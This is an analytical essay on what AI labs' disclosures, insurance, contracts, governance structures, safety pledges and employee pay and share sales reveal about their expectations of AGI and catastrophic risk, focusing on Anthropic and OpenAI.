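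In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. He is right about how little Anthropic wrote, but this is poor evidence that the company is indifferent to those risks. Risk factors are meant to describe how investors could lose money, so they cover harm to the public mainly as a cause of lawsuits, regulation and lost customers.

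Anthropic's business plan may be better evidence of when it expects advanced AI than the extinction warning. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that the core of its plan was "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that rivals would beat it if it failed to do this. A company that expected AI to remain a modest helper in research would be unlikely to choose such a plan. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to tell investors this, because it implies faster growth.

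Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft, and said the returns were unclear. But earlier in September it reported that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in a sample week in July. That seems low for a company whose head sees at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, although some safety work needs skilled people more than chips.

Anthropic also warned that it might delay or withhold a model for more safety testing, which could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that by the end of November the company had delayed training its next model. If safety was the main reason, the delay is stronger evidence of concern than anything in the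 S-1, because Anthropic loses sales when a model is late.

### Who pays when something goes wrong?

Anthropic told investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Even a disaster far smaller than extinction could cost more than the whole insurance industry can pay. Hurricane Katrina, the most expensive single event in insurance history, cost insurers about $100 billion in today's money. The severe AI scenario in the AIUC report would cause direct losses of about the same size, and the botnet Amodei fears could do several times as much damage.

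*Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"* (Sellers, 2026) quotes the head of cyber insurance at the insurer Liberty calling the warning "a signal". The warning helps insurers gauge how large a customer thinks its losses could be, but to set a price they also need to know how likely those losses are.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is an example of a more ordinary loss. Authors had sued the company for using pirated copies of their books, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). Anthropic's share sale made the last $450 million due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

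Insurance did not cover the full $1.5 billion settlement, but Anthropic could easily afford it. The settlement equals about 1% of the $131 billion the company had on hand before the share sale. A company with that much cash has little need to insure losses of this size, so a lack of cover does not show that it thinks such losses are unlikely.

Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, lists two other disclosures:

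- Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay another party's losses without an upper limit. Software companies often promise to protect business customers from copyright claims, so these may show only that Anthropic wanted to win contracts.
- The cost of its directors' and officers' insurance is rising. This insurance pays when someone sues a company's leaders over their decisions. Companies usually pay more for it when they go public, because they gain thousands of shareholders who could sue.

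AI agents make such promises harder to value. Anthropic warned that agents acting for users could lead to large, unpredictable claims and that its contracts might not protect it, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

OpenAI's cover also looks small compared with what it might owe. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would have paid a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money to cover its own losses, and had discussed creating a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to insure itself. A captive can spread a loss over several years, but the money would still come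 from OpenAI.

### What labs want from liability law

In 2024, California legislators considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. Anthropic asked them to remove most of the enforcement that could take place before any harm occurred, and to hold developers responsible if they caused a disaster. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should set the rules. The governor vetoed the bill.

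Anthropic has since asked for stronger rules. Its policy framework for advanced AI says that Congress should not override state law unless it passes a rigorous federal system for catastrophic risks, and that even then people should generally keep their right to sue under state law. Preserving that right goes against Anthropic's financial interest, since it would be among the companies that people sued. Its requests for specific wording in actual bills would be better evidence, because a company risks little by supporting a general principle.

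Labs seem to have said much less in public about compulsory insurance.

### A company that cannot pay for the harm

Lawsuits deter a company only up to the value of what it can lose. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986.

Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion and has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion a year, but the owners can lose only their $1 trillion, so their expected loss is $10 billion a year. A safety measure that costs $20 billion a year and halves the risk would prevent $50 billion of expected harm a year but save the owners only $5 billion, so owners who cared only about money would reject it.

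They would also refuse to insure the harm. Write p for the yearly chance of disaster, H for the harm and A for the value of the company. An insurer has to charge at least pH for full cover, while the owners expect to lose pA without it. Owners who care only about average profit buy the cover only if

pH ≤ pA, or equivalently H ≤ A.

A lab that could cause ten times more harm than it is worth will turn down full cover whether it puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% or 10%, because the premium and the owners' expected loss both rise in proportion to that chance. Its lack of catastrophe insurance therefore doesn't show which figure it believes. Cautious owners would pay somewhat more than their expected loss, pA, but not ten times as much. Partial cover wouldn't help them either. If the harm came to $10 trillion, a lab with $1 trillion of insurance would still owe victims $9 trillion and go bankrupt.

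The people who run labs may care about more than money, and a disaster would endanger them too. Still, the example shows that Anthropic's 2024 preference for liability after a disaster was a weak commitment, because the company could not have paid for the largest disasters.

Compulsory insurance would correct only part of the problem. If the law required $20 billion of cover, halving a 1% risk would cut the fair premium by $100 million, far less than the $20 billion cost of the safety measure. Requiring the full $10 trillion would amount to a ban, because no insurer could provide it. A smaller policy could still help if the insurer inspected the lab and refused to cover careless work.

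In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil suggested making labs pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. If a lab had 1,000 such accidents for every $10 trillion disaster, charging an extra $10 billion per accident would make the lab pay the full expected cost of the disaster while it still had the money. A court would first have to estimate how often small accidents turn into disasters, and nobody has reliable figures for that.

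## What do AGI clauses and lab charters show?

An AGI clause changes the rights or payments in a contract once someone declares or verifies that AGI exists, so each side gains or loses depending on when AGI arrives. The best-known one, in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, lasted from 2019 until April 2026. Labs have also put promises about AGI into their charters and safety policies, though they can often rewrite these without anyone else's approval.

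### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause to the July 2019 announcement of Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI. In it, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

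If AGI came early, OpenAI would keep it and Microsoft would have rights only to older models. Microsoft's agreement to these terms is therefore weak evidence that it did not expect AGI within a few years. If the licence alone had to earn back its $1 billion investment, at $200 million a year, Microsoft would have needed at least five years without AGI. But Microsoft was also buying a share of OpenAI's future profits and gaining a large cloud customer, which might have justified the investment even if AGI came early.

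OpenAI and Microsoft later agreed on a definition of AGI based on profit. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

This threshold has little to do with intelligence. Alphabet made about $100 billion of profit in 2024, mostly from advertising. An AI that proved famous theorems but earned little would not meet the threshold. The definition did protect Microsoft, because AGI would end its licence only once OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay Microsoft its full share.

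In February 2025, OpenAI alone could still decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration, according to *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025). Microsoft therefore stood to lose from such declarations when its CEO, Satya Nadella, dismissed them as "benchmark hacking" that month.

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. OpenAI (2025) listed the new terms. If the panel verified AGI:

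- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, but those rights would no longer be exclusive;
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030;
- the agreement under which OpenAI shared its revenue with Microsoft would end;
- Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology to build AGI of its own without a limit on computing power.

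OpenAI would still have benefited most from an early AGI, but Microsoft now had much less to lose. OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft about 20% of its revenue. At the $25 billion a year it was earning by February 2026, ending those payments would have saved OpenAI about $5 billion a year.

That month the companies said the contractual definition of AGI had not changed. Two months later, in April 2026, they made the definition irrelevant to the payments. Under the new terms, OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but only up to a total cap. Microsoft stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI, and its licence through 2032 became non-exclusive.

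An early AGI could still benefit OpenAI, because the total revenue it shares with Microsoft is capped. The companies have not disclosed the cap, but suppose OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, up to a total of $40 billion. If OpenAI takes in $150 billion by the end of 2030, it pays $30 billion. If AGI raises that revenue to $1 trillion, it pays $40 billion instead of the $200 billion it would owe without a cap. Microsoft would recover part of the difference as a shareholder, since it owned about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring.

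### Why did the companies drop the clause?

Under the new terms, OpenAI pays more than it would have under the old ones if AGI comes early, and less if it comes late. Suppose its payments are the same every year. If the panel had verified AGI at the end of 2028, the old terms would have stopped the payments then, whereas the new terms require two more years of payments. If verification had come at the end of 2035, OpenAI would make payments for five fewer years under the new terms.

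A company that cared only about these payments, and thought one of the two dates had to be right, would accept the new terms unless it gave the earlier date more than a five-in-seven chance (about 71%). OpenAI's signature is therefore some evidence that it was not almost certain of a verified AGI by 2028. But OpenAI might have signed even if its estimate was above 71%, because it also gained a cap and the freedom to license its models to others. It may also have expected AGI soon but doubted that the panel would agree.

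Microsoft and OpenAI may have made the change because both thought AGI was near and wanted to settle their rights beforehand. If so, they would have spelled out what happened to models built after AGI, as they did in October 2025. Microsoft would also have compensated OpenAI for giving up the chance to stop paying, and the cap may have been part of that compensation.

Nolan describes negotiations before the October deal that lasted nearly a year and reportedly caused significant tension. If both companies had thought AGI was remote, the clause would have been worth little to either, and they would have had no reason to fight over it. But Microsoft might have fought hard because it feared a false declaration, even if it thought real AGI was decades away.

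The companies may also have dropped the clause because it would have complicated a public sale of OpenAI's shares. Investors would struggle to value a company whose largest partner's payments could end when a panel voted. If so, the companies would have wanted a fixed end date and a cap, which investors can factor into a valuation, whatever either company thought about AGI. Five weeks after the change, Gioino (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that OpenAI was heading for a public share sale.

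The share sale seems the best explanation, although a belief that AGI was near could have made the problem more urgent. Knowing how much Microsoft gave up to remove the clause would help to separate the effect of the sale from the effect of that belief. But the companies changed the licence, the revenue sharing in both directions and the AGI term together, so outsiders cannot work out what Microsoft gave up for any one of them.

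### Amazon's investment in OpenAI

In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. It would provide $15 billion at first and the other $35 billion once OpenAI met "certain conditions", which the announcement did not name. The Information had reported that the later money could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI.

If that report is right, AGI would bring OpenAI more money from Amazon, whereas it would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. But the condition is weak evidence of what Amazon believes about AGI, because a share sale alone would also satisfy it. If Amazon saw an 80% chance of a share sale and an independent 10% chance of AGI over the same period, the chance of having to pay the $35 billion would be 82%, only two points higher than with the share sale alone.

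### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race with too little time for safety. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

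Some forecasts now come close to meeting that trigger. Lifland and colleagues, for example, expect AI to overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027. Yet OpenAI has not announced that it will stop competing with Anthropic or anyone else.

OpenAI could have several reasons for continuing to compete. It might think that it is ahead, in which case its promise to help a rival doesn't apply, or that none of its rivals is careful enough to deserve help. It might also have no intention of keeping the promise. So the fact that it is still competing is very weak evidence of when it expects AGI.

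No rival signed the Charter, and OpenAI decides when the Charter's conditions are met. Willison found in April 2026 that the text had not changed since at least March 2019, but a company can easily leave a promise on its website for seven years if nobody can enforce it. The promise is good evidence of what OpenAI's leaders worried about in 2018 but poor evidence of what they would do now.

### The profit cap and the warning to investors

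In 2019, OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to OpenAI's nonprofit.

The cap suggests that OpenAI's founders took seriously the possibility of enormous profits from AGI. It is weaker evidence of what the investors believed. They may have accepted the cap because they saw no chance of a hundredfold return and so gave up nothing, or because they expected AGI to produce such a return and thought $1 billion was still an excellent result.

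OpenAI also warned that an investment in the company was best viewed "in the spirit of a donation", because it was "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". This was an unusually direct acknowledgement that bets on extreme outcomes may be worthless to the winner. The warning also served a legal purpose, since an investor who had read it would find it harder to complain about losing everything. Investors later provided billions of dollars, so they evidently expected money to matter for long enough to make the investment worthwhile.

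OpenAI removed the cap in its October 2025 restructuring and gave investors ordinary shares. In May, it had said that the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies. That explanation may be sincere, but OpenAI also needed the money. SoftBank and other investors had made some of their funding conditional on the restructuring, according to Nolan, so they clearly cared about getting ordinary shares.

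The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft's stake of about 27% was worth $135 billion, which values the company at $500 billion. Tenfold growth would bring that to about $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares. The nonprofit can therefore still gain from extraordinary success, but investors' returns are no longer capped at a fixed multiple of their investment.

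### What survived at OpenAI?

The Foundation can appoint every director of the company, and its safety committee can veto decisions that affect safety. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, but the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino that this mattered little because state attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety. But nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, and Fried doubts that the current directors are much more constrained than the 2023 directors were.

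These powers bind OpenAI more tightly than the Charter does, because OpenAI agreed to them with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. But OpenAI can still ask to modify the agreement. That concerns Fried more than the missing word, and he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for a change to make a share sale easier.

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit have used their control against management once, when they fired Altman in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned within days, and the directors who cared most about safety lost their seats. The episode suggests that formal control is weak when employees can leave, especially if they own shares that would lose value.

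The Foundation recently chose Christiano as a director, which may be better evidence of current beliefs than anything in the Charter. He puts the chance of an AI takeover within a year at about 10%, and he now helps oversee one of the companies that might cause it. But OpenAI gave up little by appointing him, since he is only one director among several.

### Anthropic's trust

In 2023, Anthropic described a trust that would eventually choose most of the company's board. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents it as a way to prepare corporate governance for the challenges and opportunities of "transformative AI". The trust would first choose one of five directors, then two and later three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

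Fried thinks Anthropic's structure reveals more about its founders than OpenAI's does, because Anthropic chose its structure freely while OpenAI kept adapting an existing nonprofit as it needed funds. But the trust's power is indirect. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the S-1 gives the trust no authority over strategy or daily management. A trustee who thought a training run was too dangerous would have to persuade the directors to stop it or help replace them.

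The trust did not always have a working majority either. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post by loops (2026), reports that in early October 2026 the trust controlled four of seven board seats but had left one empty. That left three trust directors and three others, including Dario Amodei, who as chief executive could break a tie. If the two groups had voted against each other, Amodei's side would have won.

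Anthropic also allowed large enough supermajorities of its stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent, though the required share would rise over time. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call this power a "kill switch" and think it makes the arrangement safer for investors.

They draw a comparison with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided not to renew the licence of the brand's Israeli seller, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value in the months that followed. A year later, Unilever overrode the directors and gave the seller permanent rights. Guardians who know that investors can remove them may avoid such fights, but they may also give way when safety would be expensive.

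Outsiders have never had a full account of how the trust can be changed. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that one way to pass an amendment under an older charter required 85% of the votes, excluding the trust's own, but said it was unclear whether that rule covered the trust agreement. The loops post found no way in the September 2026 charter to override the trust without its consent. It presumed that the method was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

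The November share sale moved more power to insiders. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Anthropic created a class of shares for employees other than the founders, with votes on a few matters and no claim on profits. People who work on the models may know more about their dangers than investors do, but they also own shares that gain value when Anthropic grows quickly.

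### The founders' 50.1% vote

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. Issuing more shares cannot dilute this voting power, and the founders keep it even if they give away most of their wealth, as they have pledged to do. Lichtenberg (2026) describes two limits on the share in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes follow those of ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

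Founders would want such a share if they expected AGI soon and feared that shareholders would push them to build it recklessly, but also if they simply liked being in charge. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of all companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, as did 15 of the 31 technology companies. Most of the companies with more than one class were not preparing for AGI.

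This control may not have cost the founders much money. Since 1980, technology companies that went public with multiple share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. The share is a recent decision, so it reflects what the founders want in 2026, while the trust dates from Anthropic's early years.

The trust is much rarer than the founders' vote, which makes it better evidence of unusual concern. Gioino counts only three for-profit companies that have ever given mission guardians power over investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. But a lab without such a trust is not necessarily less worried about AI. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded a company devoted to safe superintelligence, did not adopt one.

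### Promises to pause

AI labs have also published safety policies with conditions for stopping development. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. In February 2026, it dropped this promise to pause unilaterally and said instead that it would delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models.

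OpenAI loosened its policy too. Under its first framework, in December 2023, OpenAI would not release a model that still posed a high risk after safeguards, or further develop one that posed a critical risk. In April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Google DeepMind has also said that its measures may depend on whether other labs adopt similar ones.

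A lab might weaken a promise because it thinks the danger is small, or because it thinks AGI is close and rivals could reach it during a pause. In the month Anthropic dropped its promise, Amodei gave even odds of powerful AI within one to three years, so the change is poor evidence that he had stopped expecting it.

California law has made these policies slightly more binding. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. A company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes its reasons.

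The policies have sometimes placed burdens on the labs, as when Anthropic released its May 2025 model under stricter safeguards. The table compares the policies with the other provisions.

| Provision | Does it bind? | Who can change it? | Known cost to its author | Date of the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI AGI clause | It did until April 2026 | Both companies together | Long disputes between them | 2019, with revisions |
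| OpenAI's promise to assist a safer rival | Nobody can easily enforce it | OpenAI | None | 2018 |
| OpenAI's profit cap | It did until October 2025 | OpenAI, its investors and state officials | Harder fundraising | 2019 |
| OpenAI Foundation's control | Yes | OpenAI, with state officials' agreement | The 2023 crisis | Founding, revised in 2025 |
| Anthropic's trust | Yes, through the board | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | Some slower decisions, perhaps | 2023, kept in 2026 |
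| Anthropic founders' vote | Yes | Lapses when fewer than three founders remain | Little, if any | 2026 |
| Labs' safety policies | Partly, in California | Each lab | Extra safeguards and delays | 2023, looser since |

OpenAI gave up the profit cap and the AGI clause when they conflicted with its financial interests, but it has kept the promise in its Charter, which has cost it nothing. A provision's survival is therefore weak evidence that a lab still believes in it, unless keeping it has become expensive.

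### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a voluntary delay to its next frontier Claude model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that AI development needed to slow down at "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". Citing the essay, Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. The company said it would use the delay of at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

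Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei expected them to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months. It had earlier held back the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse.

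Anthropic's recent growth gives a rough upper estimate of the cost. Its revenue rose by roughly 45% between the second and third quarters, or about 19% every six weeks. If the delay pushed all later growth back by six weeks, revenue would be about 16% lower at any given date, a loss of $2.7 billion in a quarter the size of the third. The true cost is probably smaller, because Anthropic will keep selling the new models it released on 9 November.

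Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the company announced the delay. At its mid-2026 valuation of $965 billion, a 7% rise is worth about $68 billion. Other news may have affected the price, and Amodei could not have been sure how investors would react. Still, if investors reward a delay, a chief executive who cared only about the share price might announce one too.

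Anthropic had other reasons to slow down. Several safety researchers had broken with the company, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters the day its shares began trading. It had also been short of computing power all year, and delaying pretraining, which uses a lot of it, could free chips for customers.

Amodei described Anthropic's voluntary steps as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles", where the principles are his proposals for AI legislation. The steps are convincing evidence of that belief only if a company without it would be unlikely to take them. Six weeks is short enough that a less worried company might have accepted it for the publicity, but moving more than 100 skilled people away from building models is harder to explain as a publicity measure.

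Anthropic has been less willing to make sacrifices for a related proposal. Amodei wants a legal minimum wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab can use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try 14 days on its own. The proposed minimum is about four to six times as long, which gives an idea of how much more delay Anthropic would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

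Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 in October that Anthropic would not slow down alone. The November delay is a modest exception. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he accepts that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing despite a short-term disadvantage. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. By continuing, the company implies that it thinks safe development is possible, but not that it thinks the risk is low.

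If Anthropic extends the delay past January while OpenAI and Google release stronger models, it will start to lose customers, and the decision will become much better evidence of how worried the company is.

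## What do pay, vesting and share sales show?

People who work at AI labs also make choices with their own money. Much of their pay is in shares that vest, meaning employees gradually come to own them, typically over four years. An employee who expects AI to cause a disaster in that time, or to create such abundance that money hardly matters, should value those shares less than a colleague who expects neither.

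### What is a four-year grant worth?

Suppose an employee is due $1 million of shares in four equal yearly instalments. She thinks there is a 20% chance each year that AI will either destroy the world or make money nearly useless. The chance that the first instalment will do her any good is 80%, and it falls to 64%, 51% and 41% for the next three. The grant is therefore worth, as a share of its face value,

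(0.80 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41) / 4 ≈ 0.59,

or about $590,000, if the share price stays the same. A colleague who puts the yearly chance at 2% would value the same grant at about $950,000. An employer that offered them $750,000 in cash instead could tell them apart, because only the first would take it.

But an expected rise in the share price can hide the difference. If the price rises 25% in every year that life continues as normal, the rise offsets the 20% risk (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and the grant is worth its full $1 million to the frightened employee. At 50% a year, it is worth $1.6 million to her, so she turns down the cash. Such growth is plausible at an AI lab. Investors paid the equivalent of $58.90 for an Anthropic share in the funding round of May and June 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*) and 41% more, $83, in its initial public offering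 (IPO) in November.

Ordinary worries also lower the value of a grant. An employee who never thinks about AGI but sees a 10% chance each year of losing her job would value the grant at about $770,000.

### OpenAI's shorter wait

Technology start-ups usually make new employees wait a year for their first shares, a rule called a cliff. OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and ended it that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Musk's xAI made a similar change that summer. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told staff that OpenAI wanted new employees to take more risks. Under the old rule, they could lose their jobs before receiving any shares.

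If the first year's shares arrive monthly instead of all at once after 12 months, the $1 million grant is worth only about $22,000 more to the employee who sees a 20% chance that the world will end.

Competition for staff explains the change better. Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* argues that OpenAI now worries more about missing out on a top researcher than about one leaving after six months with a lot of money. A lab that expected AGI within two years might make the same judgement, since it would need good people immediately and care less about keeping them until 2029. But such a lab would have more reason to shorten the whole four-year schedule than to drop the initial one-year wait.

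### What labs pay for researchers

Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating how widely Meta made such offers. The New York Times reported that summer that after Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down an offer from Meta, the company doubled it to about $250 million over four years, possibly with $100 million of that in the first year.

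Someone who expected AGI soon would value the package only slightly more if more of the money came early. If Deitke received $100 million in the first year and $50 million in each of the next three, the package would be worth $158 million to someone who put the risk at 20% a year, compared with $148 million if it were paid in equal instalments.

Meta could have made these offers without expecting AGI. It is buying roughly $140 billion of equipment in 2026, and if one researcher made that equipment 0.2% more productive, the gain would pay for a $250 million package.

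High pay did not always keep people. At least two recruits to Meta's new superintelligence lab returned to OpenAI within two months, according to Wired. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that a researcher whose package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion left Meta in September 2026 after a year. If the package was due to pay out over several years, the researcher gave up a lot of money by leaving, but may have had an even more valuable offer.

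OpenAI expected to spend about $6 billion on stock pay in 2025, nearly half its projected revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI drops equity waiting period to encourage risk-taking*. Anthropic's stock pay was $1.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 6% of revenue, according to the Chinese-language report *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026). These figures are hard to compare. Under US accounting rules, if shares vest only after a company goes public, the company generally does not record their cost until then, and Anthropic had not yet gone public.

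The shares Anthropic has promised its staff are better evidence of what they would lose by leaving than of when they expect AGI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) counts about 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which are promises of shares to employees who stay long enough. These units were worth $85 billion at the IPO price. The rest of the $232.5 billion equity pool is options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, on average $2.91. Employees who stay for the units may think AGI is decades away, or they may expect it in 2028 and want to be rich by then.

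Amodei has forecast that powerful AI may be only a few years away, and his own pay is only weak evidence that he doubts it. *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Anthropic awarded him about 2.9 million units in 2026, which pay out quarterly over the next several years if he stays. The units were worth about $244 million at the IPO price, roughly 1% of what he already owned, and he would have gained nothing by refusing them.

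### Who has sold, and how much?

OpenAI has never listed its shares, so its employees can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale. Such sales help start-ups keep staff without going public (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's founders sold to the banks that ran its IPO, and other staff could start selling on the first day of trading.

| Sale | Sellers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, to SoftBank, late 2024 | Current and former staff | Up to $1.6 billion |
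| OpenAI, to SoftBank, 2025 | Staff | $1 billion |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | More than 600 current and former staff | $6.6 billion |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Its seven founders | $1.96 billion |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Other staff and insiders | At most 315 million shares ($26 billion at the IPO price) |

In OpenAI's October 2025 share sale, about 75 people sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. They accounted for about a third of the sale's total value, and the other sellers averaged roughly $8 million. OpenAI had tripled the limit from $10 million because investors wanted to buy more.

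The people who reached the $30 million limit may have wanted to sell much more. But CNBC reported that OpenAI had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion, so employees as a group sold only about two thirds of what they could have. The sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale* (2025), which means they sold about 1.3% of the company.

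Earlier sellers don't seem to have known anything the market didn't. Fortune (2024) reported that SoftBank's 2024 offer came when OpenAI was valued at $157 billion. The valuation more than tripled in the next ten months, although the share price rose by less because OpenAI also issued new shares.

Some Anthropic employees also sold shares privately before the IPO, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* that employees could sell 10% of their holdings on the first trading day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. Ordinary employees don't have to disclose their sales, so outsiders don't know how many have sold under these terms.

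### The founders' identical sales

Each of Anthropic's seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares in the IPO, about 1.4% of their stake, for roughly $280 million. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) notes that the public paid $111.50 per share in the first trade, while the founders received $83. The founders' sales add up to 23,648,646 shares, the same total Anthropic (2026) gives for all existing holders who sold in the offering.

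Seven people are unlikely to have identical views on AI, so their identical sales probably followed a common plan. When Anthropic disclosed the sales, it expected a price of $70–78 a share. At the $74 midpoint, 3,378,378 shares are worth almost exactly $250 million, so the founders seem to have chosen a round sum of cash and worked out how many shares would raise it.

One director, Chris Liddell, bought 60,240 shares at the IPO price for $5 million, also a round sum. Buying is usually better evidence than selling because people have fewer reasons to do it. Still, a new director may buy shares partly to show support, and $5 million may be a small part of Liddell's wealth.

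### Why believers sell

An employee whose savings are nearly all in one company has good reason to sell even if she expects the price to rise. Suppose she owns $10 million of shares that are equally likely to triple or become worthless. Their expected gain is 50%. If she keeps them all, she has an even chance of ending up with nothing. If she sells half, she ends up with either $20 million or $5 million.

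Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a person's satisfaction. A person who fits this assumption would sell three quarters of these shares, worth $7.5 million, even though she expects the company to do very well.

Tax is another reason to sell. Employees in the US owe income tax when restricted stock units vest after a listing, and many sell some of the shares to pay it. Others sell to buy a house, or because they want cash after years of owning shares they could not sell. OpenAI required employees to hold their shares for at least two years, so many of those who joined after ChatGPT's release had their first chance to sell in October 2025.

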